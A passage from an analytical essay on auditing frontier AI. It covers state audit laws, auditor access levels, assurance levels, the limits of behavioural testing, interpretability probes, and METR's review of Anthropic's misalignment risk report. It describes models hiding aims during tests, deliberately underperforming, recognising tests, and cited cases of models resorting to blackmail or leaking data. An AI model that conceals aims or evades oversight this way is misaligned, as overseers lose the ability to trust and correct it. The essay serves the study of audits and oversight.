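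For audits, the objection is still mostly about the future, because only Illinois requires frontier developers to be audited and no developer yet faces conflicting mandates. The states have also tried to limit duplication. California's agency must, where practicable, accept audits done for substantially similar requirements. Illinois forbids its cities to regulate frontier models, which prevents a local mandate like New York City's.

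Illinois will also let a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if that rule is about as strict on incident reporting and requires equivalent independent audits. The White House accord doesn't seem to qualify, because its four layers don't include incident reports. Congress has considered proposals that might qualify. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on audits by independent verification organisations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title.

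A single national audit would be cheaper for developers and easier for buyers to understand. Those benefits would not justify Congress replacing the Illinois audit with a promise to publish documents. Giving auditors at least as much access as Illinois does matters more than reducing the number of rulebooks.

### From outputs to internals

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what it can access. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses a scale of access, and its main levels are listed below with illustrative questions.

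| Access | What the auditor sees | A question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's outputs | Does the model give men and women different advice? |
| Outside-the-box | Documents about the model and the company | Did the company run the tests that it promised? |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Was the model close to giving a different answer? |
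| White-box | The weights and the activity inside the model | Does the model internally register a statement as false while asserting it? |

On this scale, most tests in Singapore's AI Verify pilot were behavioural, and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is mainly outside-the-box. The Illinois law clearly gives auditors access to documents. It is debatable whether the materials they "reasonably" need include the model's weights, and the answer may depend on what the developer promises in its framework.

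Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels grade the whole audit, not just the auditors' access.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mostly about a particular system. The paper describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

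The labels would help buyers, because "independently audited" can now mean almost anything. They would also make it harder for a company to present a two-week test of one chatbot as a verdict on the company's safety. However, companies might treat AAL-1 as a pass, even though the level only describes how thoroughly the auditor looked and a company could do badly at any level.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover more than the Illinois rules do. Besides misuse and the theft of models, they include unintended behaviour, such as errors that harm a user because a system performs unreliably. A dangerous torque value could be one such error. They also want the auditor to examine the company as a whole, since an unreleased model can still do damage inside the company or leak out of it.

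Deep access creates security risks, because an auditor's laptop gives thieves another way to steal a model. The paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share, though the auditor would have to trust that system.

Yearly audits also go out of date. The paper proposes that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. Auditors would study things that change slowly, such as governance, at intervals, review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically in between. Illinois requires only the yearly audit, so a new model could be in use for almost a year before the next report.

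### What good behaviour can't show

Auditors need more access most when they check claims about what a model is not doing. Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulators increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden aims, while auditors mostly have tests of its outputs. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access a rule assumes and the access outsiders can get.

Their reasoning starts from the kind of claim being audited. Bias is a pattern in a system's outputs, so enough outputs can reveal it. A capability is also easy to show when it exists, because a single piece of working attack code shows that the model can write it. The manufacturer's 500 maintenance questions are similar, since an auditor can tell from the answer alone whether a torque value is correct.

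A hidden aim is different because the model may have a reason to conceal it. If it does so throughout a test, the record will be the same as for a model without that aim. Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability have the same problem if the model might deliberately do badly in the test.

A little probability shows how far this argument goes. Let *h* be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden aim. Let *q* be the chance that such a model gives itself away in any one test, and suppose that a model without the aim always passes. After *n* independent tests with nothing suspicious, the probability of a hidden aim is

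*h*(1 − *q*)ⁿ ÷ [*h*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − *h*]

Suppose *h* is 10% and the auditor runs 300 tests without seeing a slip. If the model would slip once in 100 tests on average, the probability falls to about 0.5%. If it would slip once in 10,000, the probability falls only to 9.7%. If it never slips, the probability stays at 10%, however many tests the auditor runs.

Seth and Sankarapu are right that clean tests can't prove the absence of a hidden aim, but they can still make clumsy concealment much less likely. Nobody knows *q*, and it probably gets smaller as models improve, because a model that recognises a test is less likely to slip during one. The paper cites research in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked data when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and could distinguish tests from real use.

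The paper's comparison of laws is less reliable than its reasoning. Its inventory has 21 entries, including 17 laws, guidelines and similar documents that 13 jurisdictions adopted or strengthened after 2019. For each entry, the paper scores the access that the accepted evidence implies and the access that outsiders routinely get. None of the seven discussed in detail fully closes the gap between the two, though Singapore's AI Verify comes closest. But few legal texts specify a level of access, so another reader could score some of them differently. In the paper's own test, changing the disputed scores did not alter the overall result.

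### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry. They also propose that developers extend the access they already give some evaluators before release to include evidence from inside the model.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. To build one, researchers collect activity from answers they know to be honest or deceptive and find the weighted sum of signals that best separates the two. In activation patching, they test cause and effect by copying internal activity from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes. They can also compare the model's internals before and after a stage of training to look for what changed.

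There is evidence that these methods can detect what a model's outputs don't reveal. In one study that the paper cites, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Another study found that a model's internal tendency to refuse a request could drop sharply partway through its reasoning, before it had written an answer.

If deception is rare, false alarms will outnumber correct ones, as with the maintenance assistant's safety filter. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers will raise 999 false alarms. That may be good enough for choosing which answers an investigator should read, but not for accusing a model of deception.

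A deeper problem is that researchers train a probe on examples of deception they already have, usually from situations they set up themselves. A model with an aim nobody has thought of might look different inside, and the probe would then find nothing. A clean result from a probe is therefore open to the same objection as a clean behavioural test, although it may be harder for a model to disguise its internal activity than its words.

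The paper also relies on an experiment in which teams searched for a hidden objective that other researchers had planted in a model. Teams with interpretability tools (methods for studying a model's internals) did much better than a team without access to the data. This is good evidence for more access but weaker evidence for the tools themselves, because the teams also differed in what data they could see.

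Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are necessary but not yet sufficient, and ask for a pilot instead of a legal mandate. This is reasonable, but a voluntary pilot will miss any developer that declines to take part. Their other remedy could come sooner and cost very little. A law could require audit reports to state which conclusions rest on outputs alone, and forbid developers from claiming that a model has no hidden aims when the auditor reported only that it found none.

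### METR's review of Anthropic

An outside review published in October 2026 by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, shows these limits in practice. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report in which the company claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) was low. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

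METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But it agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A certificate would have left out most of this information. A buyer who read only "low risk, independently reviewed" might assume that the reviewer had confidence in the safeguards, even if the rating depended on the model's limited capabilities. A safety engineer would distinguish a machine that is safe because its guard works from one that is safe because its motor is still too weak to hurt anybody.

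METR's reason also limits how long its conclusion can last. The claim described the situation in July, and the review came out about three months later. A more capable model would weaken the main support for the conclusion, even if Anthropic had changed nothing else. Brundage and colleagues would want this sort of finding to lapse automatically. Evidence of limited capability can also be misleading, since a model might perform worse in a test than it is able to.

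METR wasn't confident that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers would conclude "low risk" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. For someone who initially thought the two equally likely, a favourable review should raise the estimated chance of low risk from 50% to 60%, a small gain for a review that may have taken experts weeks.

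The withheld examples are the best argument in this case for giving auditors more access. After seeing them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who read only the public version would have been too optimistic. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR this unfavorable material. Under a law that lets developers redact their audit reports, buyers may see only the more optimistic version.

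An auditor under the Illinois law would mainly check whether Anthropic had followed its framework, and might find full compliance without judging how dangerous the models were. The same section of the law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor couldn't ignore the risk report entirely. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a claim that a critical reviewer tentatively accepts would probably be exempt.

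If the manufacturer buys its model from a developer with a review like this, it should ask which models the reviewer covered, what they saw beyond the public documents, and why they reached their conclusion. The answers matter more if the assistant will change pump settings than if it only answers questions. If the supplier replaces the model with a more capable one, the manufacturer should stop relying on a conclusion that depended on the old model's limits.
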